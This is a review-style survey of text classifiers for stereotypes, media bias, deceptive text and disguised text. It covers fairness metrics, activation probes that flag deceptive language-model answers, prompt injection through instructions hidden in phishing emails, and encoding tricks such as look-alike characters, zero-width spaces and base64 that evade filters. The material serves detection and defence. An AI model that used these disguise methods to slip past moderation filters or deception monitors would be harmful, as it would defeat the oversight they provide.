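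StereoDetect is a dataset of about 9,100 sentences with five labels: stereotype, anti-stereotype, other bias, neutral with a group term, and neutral without one. The neutral sentences about groups are facts from Wikipedia and false versions of those facts written by GPT-4o.

By this standard, a statistic about a group is neutral, whether true or false, as long as it doesn't overgeneralize. "Most nurses in the United States are women" is neutral. Leaving out "most" can make a statement biased, as in "Nurses are women". The label also ignores how someone uses a statistic. A true crime figure posted to smear a group would still be neutral, though a hate speech policy might cover the post.

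The definition helps less when someone is criticizing a stereotype. "It is lazy to assume that Asians are good at math" contains the group, the relation and the attribute, but it should count as neutral because the writer rejects the generalization. The neutral sentences about groups in StereoDetect are encyclopedic statements and altered copies of them, so a classifier has little chance to learn the difference between quoting a stereotype and endorsing it. False alarms seem likely, as with the hate speech classifiers that flagged counter-speech.

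On StereoDetect's test sentences, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large encoder reached an F1 of 0.81 for stereotypes, and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also fine-tuned, reached 0.90. Two older detectors, trained on other datasets, scored 0.43 and 0.50. The comparison favors the new models because they were trained on sentences from the same collection. But the older detectors also made mistakes that would be wrong under any definition, as when one labeled "My dog is cute" a gender stereotype and the other flagged "Man went to the mosque".

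### Slant detectors

Slant is harder to define. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 115 datasets, most of which used varying and often unstated definitions of bias. To measure how definitions affect ratings, Wessel and colleagues randomly assigned a definition to each of 354 Americans, who then rated news articles from 1 (no bias) to 6 (strong bias). For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Longer explanations of the same concept made little difference.

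Raters who shared a definition still disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.39 overall, 0.56 for political bias and only 0.11 for gender bias. Using LLMs as annotators doesn't remove the problem. Wessel and colleagues tested four, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that changing the definition usually affected the models' labels more than people's.

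A high test score may show only that a detector has learned one dataset's definition of bias. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) trained encoders on BABE, a set of 3,700 sentences from 14 American news outlets that experts had labeled as biased or not. The best encoder, RoBERTa-base, reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 on held-out BABE sentences but only 0.70 on BASIL, a collection of 300 articles from the New York Times, Fox News and the Huffington Post. The other encoders' scores fell by 16 to 21 points.

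New topics explain only part of that drop, and Fahs and colleagues cannot say how large a part. BABE's labels mark loaded wording, while BASIL's also mark slant through the choice of facts. If a report on a library opening mentions the mayor's old speeding fine, the sentence may be true and neutrally worded, but including it slants the report. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time has little evidence of this kind of slant. Fahs and colleagues also had to convert BASIL's labels from marked phrases to whole sentences, which may have added errors.

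*Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) reports that training a model to detect both stereotypes and bias improved its bias detection in nearly all cases, even when the two sets of labels came from different sources.

### Measuring a classifier's own bias

One way to measure the second kind of bias is to change the group term in a sentence and see whether the score changes. Let s(x) be the score of text x, between 0 and 1, and let x′ be the same text with another group term. The counterfactual gap is

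|s(x) − s(x′)|

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

Another measure is the difference between two groups' false positive rates, F_A − F_B. It counts wrong decisions, so it depends on a threshold. The invented scores below, all for harmless sentences, show how the two measures relate.

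| Harmless sentence | Score with "Muslim" | Score with "Buddhist" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| My dentist is ___. | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The ___ students won the chess cup. | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Two ___ families moved in. | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The ___ man hates rainy mornings. | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The average gap is about 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags two of the four "Muslim" sentences and one of the four "Buddhist" ones, so the false positive rates are 50% and 25%, a difference of 25 points. At 0.3 the difference grows to 75 points, and at 0.8 it disappears because the classifier flags nothing. Because the difference depends on the threshold, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) recommends measures that don't require one.

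A small counterfactual gap doesn't make a classifier good, since one that gives every text the same score has a gap of zero. The gap also shouldn't always be zero. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. They focused their analysis on harmless comments, where they expected such asymmetric pairs to be rarer.

### Group terms and dialect

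Jigsaw's own work made the problem widely known. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a convolutional network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, so the network learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

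To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They then filled templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" with a range of group terms and measured the gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Each gap is at most 1, so the sum for one model over 51 terms can't exceed 51, and the reported sums probably cover all ten training runs. In that case, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages.

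A classifier can also be biased against the way a group writes, which changing group terms can't reveal. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on about 25,000 labeled tweets. They then compared its errors on tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English, using a program that estimates dialect from word choice. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the network wrongly called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labeled so many of those tweets offensive that flagging them usually matched their labels.

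Part of the bias came from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. The share was 33.1% among annotators who had been told the dialect and asked to consider what it suggested about the author's race. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

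### The 2025 audit of moderation services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, looked for similar problems in four commercial services: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Clarifai and Google Cloud's text moderation. Perspective and Clarifai use BERT-type models, while Google's service is built on PaLM 2, an LLM. The researchers tested the services on public comments released by Jigsaw, each labeled as about one gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and on 1,147 Reddit comments that they had labeled as left-leaning or right-leaning.

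For each characteristic, they compared the share of comments flagged for the majority group with the share flagged for all other groups combined. For OpenAI's service, this difference, called the demographic parity gap, was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Sexual orientation also had the largest gap in the other services. A second comparison, restricted to comments that another classifier had rated as negative toward the group, gave similar results.

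These gaps are in flag rates, not error rates. If the comments about gay people were toxic more often than those about straight people, a perfect classifier would show a gap too. A classifier can also have small gaps because it flags indiscriminately. Google's service had the smallest gaps, close to those of a program that flags at random, but it flagged far more comments than the others. Its 16 categories include topics that are sensitive but not unsafe. The disability figure doesn't compare disabled people with non-disabled people, because the "majority" group was people with physical disabilities.

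The results also depended on the threshold and on which comments were tested. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and Google's grew. On comments that mentioned both a gender and an ethnicity, OpenAI's ethnicity gap rose from 5.1 to 10.4 points, while its gender gap halved.

The audit also tested consistency by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the comments. The share that OpenAI's service flagged changed by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 13 for Clarifai. Some of that change was justified because the rewriting had made some harmful comments harmless (35 of the 300 checked by hand).

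### Debiasing with a small ensemble

Operators can't retrain a commercial classifier, but they can train a small model on its scores. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) uses a random forest to turn 34 scores from three existing classifiers into new scores for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.

They trained the forest twice. After the first round they calculated its average score for each group, separately for safe and unsafe texts. A high average on safe texts means that the forest is too suspicious of that group, and a low average on unsafe texts means that it is too lenient. The loss L is the average score for safe texts and one minus the average for unsafe ones. For the second round they drew extra training examples, choosing group i with probability

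p_i = e^(βL_i) / Σ_j e^(βL_j)

The constant β sets how strongly the sampling favors the groups with the largest losses. If safe texts about two groups have average scores of 0.4 and 0.1, the first group gets 57% of the extra examples when β = 1 and 95% when β = 10. A second constant sets the weight of the extra examples in training. The researchers also had an LLM rewrite each text for other groups and make further changes where needed, such as replacing "mosque" with "temple" when "Hindu" replaced "Muslim".

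The effect was measured as the variance of the scores across versions of a text that differed only in the group mentioned, averaged over all texts. For hate, this average fell by 66.2%. Because variance is based on squared differences, the scores moved only about 42% closer together, assuming all gaps shrank in proportion. The score for a harmless request for a funny meme celebrating Jewish culture fell from 0.39 to 0.01, while the score for the Catholic version fell from 0.02 to 0.

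The method reduced accuracy only slightly on the original test set, where the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence. On the test set with rewritten versions, it rose by over 10% for both, but this is weaker evidence because the training texts had gone through the same kind of rewriting. The operator must also run all three original classifiers on every text. Sturman and colleagues warn that the method may fail if every useful input score is biased in the same way.

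### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

A classifier generally cannot have the same recall, false positive rate and precision for every group when harmful texts are more common in one group's data, though fairness may seem to require all three. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed this in a study of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had called COMPAS biased, correctly observing that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its maker replied, also correctly, that its precision was about the same for both.

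The proof takes one line. Rearranging the formula for precision, with base rate π, recall R, precision P and false positive rate F, gives

F = π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P × R

If a classifier has the same precision and recall for two groups, but the proportion of harmful comments differs between them, its false positive rate must also differ. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments about each group, of which 300 are harmful for the first group and 100 for the second. With 80% recall and 80% precision for both, the classifier wrongly flags 60 of the 700 harmless comments about the first group (8.6%) and 20 of the 900 about the second (2.2%). If the false positive rate is instead 5% for both and recall stays at 80%, precision is 87% for the first group and 64% for the second.

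The exceptions are when base rates are equal or the classifier raises no false alarms, ignoring the useless classifier that catches nothing. Base rates in moderation data can differ widely. In Dixon and colleagues' training data, 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, according to *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), compared with about one in ten comments overall. That figure reflects how often people attack gay people in such comments, not how gay people write.

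An operator therefore has to choose which measure to equalize. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that groups can have equal recall and equal precision if their false positive rates are allowed to differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that equal recall may matter most when a flag only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates when a flag directly harms the person. By that reasoning, a forum that deletes flagged posts automatically should give priority to equal false positive rates. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using false positive rates to define fairness. A gap between groups may only mean that one group has more harmless texts that are borderline.

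Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalize error rates, but the operator must first work out which group a text belongs to, and two posts with the same score may then be treated differently. None of these measures corrects for bad labels. If annotators mistake harmless African American English for offensive language, a classifier can have equal error rates when measured against those labels and still remove more harmless posts in that dialect.

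## Deceptive text

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something that the speaker thinks is false. Unlike a hateful or stereotyped sentence, which usually contains most of the evidence a classifier needs, a lie may contain none, because whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the writer believes it.

### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

Someone who makes an error believes what they say. Misinformation is false information in circulation, and many people who spread it believe it. Novelists write false sentences without expecting readers to believe them. Persuasion can be honest or deceptive. A campaigner who sincerely argues for a new bus line isn't deceiving anyone, even if her figures are wrong.

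A true statement can also be deceptive. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of a person who writes that the Earth revolves around the Sun to seem informed, but believes the opposite.

Because intentions are hard to establish, Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-independent deception*, propose a definition that does without them. Let C be what the speaker wants the target T to do, A the speaker's action, and K(A, T) the same action plus a full and truthful account of the speaker's relevant private information. Then A is deceptive if

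P(C | K(A, T)) < P(C | A)

In other words, the target would be less likely to comply after hearing all the facts. Their example is a packet of pasta labeled as ready in three and a half minutes, which doesn't include the time to add the water. A researcher could show one group of shoppers the packet alone and another group the packet with an explanation. If the second group buys significantly less, the label is deceptive.

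This definition makes deception measurable and covers statements that are true but misleading, but it is very broad. A shopkeeper who sells a kettle without mentioning next week's sale would count as deceiving the customer. Applying the definition also requires an experiment for each text, so classifiers still have to learn from labels obtained another way.

### What the datasets label

Few datasets record what the writer believed. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines 14 public English datasets of deception, and Verma and colleagues assembled a newer collection of fake reviews, job scams, phishing emails, political claims and fake news. The table shows how much the labels differ.

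| Texts | Where the "deceptive" ones come from | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Paid workers invent a stay | The writer's instructions |
| Opinion essays | People argue against their own view | The writer's instructions |
| Messages in the game Diplomacy | Senders mark their own lies | The sender's intention |
| Posts in the game Mafia | Players draw a deceptive role | The player's role |
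| Court testimony | Evidence and verdicts contradict the speaker | The court's finding |
| Political claims | The fact-checkers at PolitiFact rate them false | Whether the claim is false |
| Phishing emails | Researchers collect real attacks | Whether the email is part of a fraud |

The Diplomacy labels fit the definition best because the sender knows which messages are lies. In the Mafia data, each document contains everything a player wrote during a game, about 4,700 words and punctuation marks on average, so much of a "deceptive" document may be true. Fact-checkers' ratings can't distinguish a politician's lies from mistakes, so a classifier trained on them learns to recognize claims that tend to be false.

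*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research. Only 12% used statements that the researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video they had also seen. In another 38%, the researchers told people to lie and relied on them to do it. In 26%, they inferred the labels from something else, such as a verdict or a reader's impression. Fake reviews were the most common subject, covered in 42% of the reports.

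### Cues from psychology

Many deception classifiers count words that psychological theories associate with lying. One theory holds that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and predicts that liars write simpler sentences and use fewer words like "but" and "except", which draw distinctions. Liars may distance themselves from a lie by saying "I" less often. Other theories predict that real memories contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones, and that liars avoid details someone could check.

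The usual tool for detecting deceptive text is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that measures how often a text uses words from categories such as self-reference, emotion and time. A linear model or a random forest then learns to score texts for deception from these frequencies. Other classifiers use n-grams, parts of speech or embeddings, which don't depend on a theory of how liars write. These classifiers learn whatever distinguishes the truthful training texts from the deceptive ones, including differences unrelated to deception.

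Velutharambath and Klinger compared LIWC categories with the labels in their 14 datasets and found no psychological cue that worked consistently across them. In eight of the datasets, "I" and related words were associated with deception instead of truth.

### Fake hotel reviews

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) is the founding study of fake review detection. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the researchers paid 400 people a dollar each to imagine they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a realistic, favorable review posing as a guest. The reviews covered 20 popular Chicago hotels. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, with a similar spread of lengths. They left out first-time reviewers, whose posts were more likely to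 be fake.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three student judges, individually | 53.1%, 56.9% and 61.9% |
| Linear SVM, parts of speech | 73.0% |
| Linear SVM, LIWC categories | 76.8% |
| Linear SVM, words and word pairs | 89.6% |
| Linear SVM, words, word pairs and LIWC | 89.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers were tested only on reviews of hotels absent from their training data, while the three students judged a sample of 160 reviews. Two of the students did not do significantly better than chance. All three tended to judge reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% of them fake.

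The best model's weights partly fit the theory about real memories. "Bathroom", "floor", "location" and "small" pointed to a truthful review, while "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "Chicago" pointed to a fake one. Contrary to the distancing theory, the fake reviews used "I" more often. Ott and colleagues suggest that the writers were trying to sound credible by emphasizing that they had been there.

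The truthful and fake reviews also came from different websites, and presumably only the truthful reviewers had stayed at the hotel. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, measured how much such differences matter. They had phone owners write truthful and false reviews of their phones, had other people write false reviews of phones they had never owned, and added Amazon reviews from verified buyers.

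| How the truthful and fake reviews differed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness only | 60.3–69.9% |
| Truthfulness and ownership | 66.2–74.2% |
| Truthfulness and source | 84.4–86.9% |
| Truthfulness, ownership and source | 87.8–88.1% |

The comparison in the last row resembles the hotel study's design and gives almost the same accuracy. Much of the hotel classifier's success may therefore have come from distinguishing TripAdvisor users from Mechanical Turk workers, although phone reviews can't show exactly how much. The problem extends beyond one study, since Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of the reports they reviewed used the hotel dataset or its later extension.

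Loconte and colleagues estimate that the 3,653 models in their review average 74.4% accuracy when half the texts are deceptive. Methods in which trained people code statements by hand reach about 70%, so they suspect a ceiling at 70–75%. More complex models have not raised accuracy much. Fine-tuned encoders and similar models did 3.5 points better than simple statistical models, and LLMs, mostly used through prompts, did 1.2 points worse than the simple models. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover the strongest LLMs of late 2026.

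Human review, the usual remedy for false alarms, is less useful for deceptive text than for hate speech. People detect deception with close to chance accuracy, and Loconte and colleagues cite recent experiments in which human involvement made an otherwise accurate detector worse.

### From one kind of deception to another

A general-purpose deception detector would have to recognize kinds of deception missing from its training data. Only 24% of the models that Loconte and colleagues reviewed had been tested on a separate dataset. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average in those tests, but the drop can be much larger when the kind of deception changes. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers trained on false opinions fell to chance accuracy on false statements about people's plans.

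Velutharambath and Klinger fine-tuned a RoBERTa encoder on each of their 14 datasets and tested it on all the others. Results were generally better within a dataset than across datasets, and better between similar datasets than between dissimilar ones. After training on a set of hotel reviews, the encoder reached an F1 of 0.76 on another set that covered hotels and electronics. When the training and test sets were swapped, it reached 0.66.

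Even these two results are weaker than they look. Half of the hotel reviews are fake, so a program that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 0.67. In the other set, about 70% of the reviews are false according to the paper's description (its table reverses the two labels), so flagging all of them would give 0.82. Accuracy can mislead too. Models trained on the Mafia and Diplomacy games had an F1 of 0 for deception because they were so heavily biased toward the truthful label, but their accuracy was still 77% and 95%, which matches the share of truthful texts in each game.

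The newest study to compare several real-world kinds of deception, by Verma and colleagues, had more encouraging results. They first removed giveaways such as the names of news sources and corrected a fake news dataset whose labels were reversed. They then selected the most useful features for each of five kinds of text. Seventeen features were selected for all five: the words "and", "in", "is", "of", "on" and "the", ten parts of speech, and a measure of capitalization. A random forest that used only features shared by at least two kinds of text did nearly as well as one that used the full text.

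This is limited evidence for a common language of deception. A feature can be useful in two domains but indicate deception in one and truthfulness in the other, as "I" does in the older datasets. The random forest was also trained and tested on the same kind of text each time. Verma and colleagues conclude from separate experiments with neural networks that what a model learns from one kind of deception does carry over to others. However, two of their five categories, political claims and fake news, may reflect falsehood more than intent to deceive.

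### Can text alone reveal a lie?

Suppose two people write the same argument that the Earth is flat, but only one of them believes it. The other is being deceptive. A classifier that sees only the text must give both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them, and its accuracy on a collection of such pairs can't exceed 50%. Classifiers can therefore detect deception from text only to the extent that people write differently when they don't believe what they are saying.

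Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to write persuasive arguments about common misconceptions, such as whether camels store water in their humps, and labeled an argument deceptive if it contradicted the writer's stated belief. In the first German version, participants reported their beliefs only after writing. Because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, participants in later German and English versions reported them both before and after.

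None of the usual language cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any version. Fine-tuned encoders, prompted LLMs and classifiers based on those cues all performed near chance on unfamiliar topics, with a macro-F1 of about 0.5. On an older dataset of opinions about subjects like abortion and euthanasia, a fine-tuned encoder reached almost 0.8. The researchers attribute such successes to regularities in how each dataset was made.

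The LLMs often confused honesty with accuracy, even though the prompt told them that intention mattered more. One writer argued that camels store water and dismissed the correct explanation, that they store fat, as a misconception. Mistral 7B judged the writer honest, explaining that the text corrected a popular error. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not do substantially better than smaller versions.

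These results don't rule out traces in other kinds of lies. Writing an argument on request resembles a debating exercise, and the writers risked nothing by lying. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that lies with serious consequences, such as those told in court, may leave stronger signs. But the results count against claims that classifiers can recognize insincerity in ordinary written arguments.

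### Scams and phishing

Scams are easier to detect because the scammer needs the reader to do something, such as log in, open a file or send money. The request and the story around it create regular patterns in the text, whatever the scammer believes. In Verma and colleagues' data, job scams and phishing emails shared 43 useful features, while all five kinds of text shared 17. The researchers link some of these features to stock phrases such as "you are selected".

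Reported accuracy is much higher for phishing classifiers than for general lie detectors. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports 94.26% accuracy and an F1 of 84.39% in a deployment setting. If the F1 is for phishing and both figures come from the same emails, the classifier made about 37 errors (missed attacks plus false alarms) for every 100 phishing emails it caught.

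LLMs remove some of the old signs of phishing, such as misspellings and awkward grammar. The same study also tested its classifiers on phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama and reports that the classifiers were resilient. Those emails date from 2025 or earlier, so they may be easier to recognize than those from current models. Style is also a weak basis for detection. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), rewording deceptive statements with a language model caused a deception classifier to accept them as truthful. However, a reworded phishing email still has to ask the recipient to do something.

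Prompted LLMs are an alternative to small classifiers. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 and reported accuracy above 90%, roughly the same as the small classifiers, though on different emails. It also found that instructions hidden in an email could manipulate the LLMs, a risk that non-LLM classifiers don't have.

A deceptive message can still be almost identical to an honest one. A fraudster can copy a bank's real security notice word for word and change only the link. The evidence is then in the sender's address and the link's destination, so a classifier that is given only the message has no evidence of the fraud.

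### Probes for deceptive answers

Activation probes use a language model's internal activity as additional evidence that its answer is deceptive. They usually score this activity with a weighted sum, like the linear text classifiers. Researchers can't ask a model about its private beliefs as they would a person, so they use proxies for deception, such as an instruction to deceive or a false answer to a question the model can answer correctly.

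*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a typical way to train a deception probe. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The same statement, for example about blue whales, follows both prompts, so the probe has to learn how the model's activity differs under the two instructions. The study tested such probes on ten datasets of more realistic deception and argues for separate probes for different types of deception.

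The paper interprets the signal as deceptive intent, but the training prompts ask the model to play a role, which is closer to fiction than to lying by the definition above. A probe trained this way might raise false alarms when a user asks for a story with a dishonest character.

Probes for deception often score very well in tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 from a 2025 study of probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one kind of fact, such as geography, and tested them on lies about another, such as science. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the AUC was 1.000 in all six combinations, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt template used to produce the lies. To guard against such shortcuts, *Caught in the Act* (2025) studied probes on six models and checked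 how many separate directions in the models' activity carried information about deception and which inputs influenced the score.

Probes can also fail completely when the training data contain no lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* fitted probes for the true answer only on cases where the model complied and answered correctly. In deceptive cases, these probes had an AUC near zero at the final layer, meaning they ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. In an honest answer, the truth matches what the model is about to say, so a probe can learn to read either one, but the two are opposites when the model lies. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases reached an AUC of 1.000, even on a model that had learned to lie because its training rewarded lying.

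A probe with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of honest answers. A probe with an AUC of 0.96 would then catch about 56% of deceptive answers, and one with an AUC of 0.999 about 98%. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about 5% of the first probe's alarms would be correct and about 9% of the second's.

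## Encoded and disguised text

A text classifier scores only the characters it receives, which may differ from what a person sees on the screen. Encoding-based evasion means writing text in altered characters or a code so that a classifier misclassifies it but the intended reader can still understand it. That reader may be a person on a social network or a language model that can decode the text.

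### From characters to tokens

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the text standard used by nearly all modern software, gives each character a number called a code point, usually written in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin letter "a" is U+0061. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same in most fonts, but its code point is U+0430, so a program treats the two as different letters.

In most neural classifiers, a tokenizer first converts the text's code points into tokens, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, developers build this vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings take several short ones. If "hello" is a single token, replacing its last letter with the Cyrillic "о" produces a rare string. The tokenizer must split this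 string into several tokens or, in word-based systems, replace it with a marker for unknown words, so what the classifier learned about the token for "hello" no longer applies.

Many recent measurements of this effect come from the related task of detecting AI-written text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector based on the RoBERTa encoder, which caught every machine-written sample in its original form. The detector missed 13% of the samples when look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text. It missed 41% when they replaced 20% of the characters, and further substitutions made almost no difference.

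Disguised text can also score higher than the original. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set the thresholds of nine AI-text detectors to flag 1% of human-written documents, then inserted invisible characters. One detector flagged 98% of the human-written documents after this change. It gave high scores to anything containing invisible characters, so disguising only the machine-written texts appeared to raise its AUC from 0.752 to 0.996. With both kinds of text disguised, its AUC was 0.576. Disguising only the harmful texts can make a test of a hate speech or jailbreak filter misleading in the same way.

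### Kinds of disguise

The table shows the main categories, using the word "hello", and the usual countermeasure for each.

| Disguise | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Style variants | ｈｅｌｌｏ (full-width letters) | Unicode normalization |
| Look-alike characters | hellо (the last letter is Cyrillic) | Look-alike table |
| Invisible characters | "hello" with a zero-width space in the middle | Deletion |
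| Altered spelling or spacing | h3llo, h e l l o | Character-level model |
| Reversible codes | aGVsbG8= (base64) | Decoding |
| Ciphers | khoor (each letter moved three places) | Deciphering, or a test for unreadable text |
| Text drawn as a picture | Large letters built from rows of symbols | Image or layout recognition |

Base64 encodes any data using 64 common characters, and anyone can decode it without a key. Software often uses it, for instance to send email attachments. Text can also be disguised by drawing its letters with other symbols, as in ASCII art. The letters then exist only in the arrangement of the symbols, so a classifier that processes the symbols in order gets no words as input.

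### Normalization and look-alike tables

Normalization converts different ways of writing the same character into a single version. For example, "é" can be stored as one code point or as "e" followed by an accent. NFKC, one form of normalization, first breaks each character into its simplest parts and replaces style variants with plain characters. It then puts accents in a fixed order and recombines them with letters where possible. The full-width "ｈｅｌｌｏ" becomes "hello", and the joined "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i".

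NFKC does not change the Cyrillic "о" in "hellо" because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin "o". *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on evaluating automatic transcription, notes that such look-alikes have no shared normalized form.

NFKC can also remove meaning, for example by turning "2⁵ = 32" into "25 = 32". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page recommends NFKC for identifiers, such as user names, and NFC, which changes less, for general text. A moderation service can avoid damaging its users' posts by normalizing only the copy it gives to the classifier.

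The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, provides a table that maps look-alike characters to a shared representative. To compute a string's "skeleton", a program separates letters from their accents, deletes normally invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its representative, and separates accents again. Text written from right to left needs some reordering first. Two strings with the same skeleton are likely to look alike, so a program can detect that "hellо", spelled with a Cyrillic "о", imitates "hello".

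Skeletons are meant for comparing strings and make poor input for a classifier. The digit 1 becomes the letter "l", so "11 apples" turns into "ll apples", and the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, turns into the English word "cop". Look-alike tables and NFKC can also conflict. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, reports that the Unicode table has about 6,565 entries. For example, the table maps the old-fashioned long s, "ſ", to "f" because of its shape, while NFKC maps it to "s" because of its meaning.

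Shill and Nandi compared the full table with a list of 47 common look-alikes. The full table reversed 98.0% of the substitutions in their test texts, and the short list reversed 61.8%. But the full table failed to restore detection, and it increased false alarms on untouched human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the short list increased them for none.

Their full cleaning procedure deleted zero-width characters, applied the short list, collapsed repeated spaces and ran NFKC. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters. The false positive rate returned to 1% for the detector that had flagged nearly all human documents. Detection of texts with look-alikes recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector. On a second dataset, where the disguise also changed some words, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%.

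Cleaning the training data as well can make a classifier worse. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to detect AI-written text, partly on a collection that contains each document in several disguised versions. Normalization turned some of these versions into exact copies of the original, which deduplication then deleted. In a sample from that collection, this removed 35.4% of the texts, including every example of look-alike characters and zero-width spaces. The table shows the share of machine-written texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over plain and disguised texts.

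| Training text | Raw text in use | Normalized text in use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Training on raw text and normalizing in use worked best. Mady and colleagues also report that detection rose from 11% to 97% for look-alike characters and from 1% to 97% for zero-width spaces. The low starting rates probably come from the model trained on normalized text and tested on raw text, since two rates that low would pull an average over twelve kinds of text below 85%. For an encoder already trained on disguised text, normalization added about three points on average.

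### Names, emoji and other scripts

A check for words that mix scripts takes less computation. "Hellо" has four Latin letters and one Cyrillic letter, which is unusual in honest writing. The check should examine each word separately, because many people write their names in two scripts, as in "Anna (Анна)". The Unicode standard treats the scripts used in Japanese as one writing system. Some legitimate words still fail a strict test, such as "Tシャツ" (Japanese for "T-shirt"), which combines a Latin letter with Japanese characters.

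A word written entirely in look-alikes from one script, such as the all-Cyrillic version of "scope", passes the test for mixed scripts. A program can find such words by searching for strings with the same skeleton in another script, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this flags many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. It suggests using context. The Cyrillic version of "circle" is reasonable in a Cyrillic web address but suspicious in one ending in ".com".

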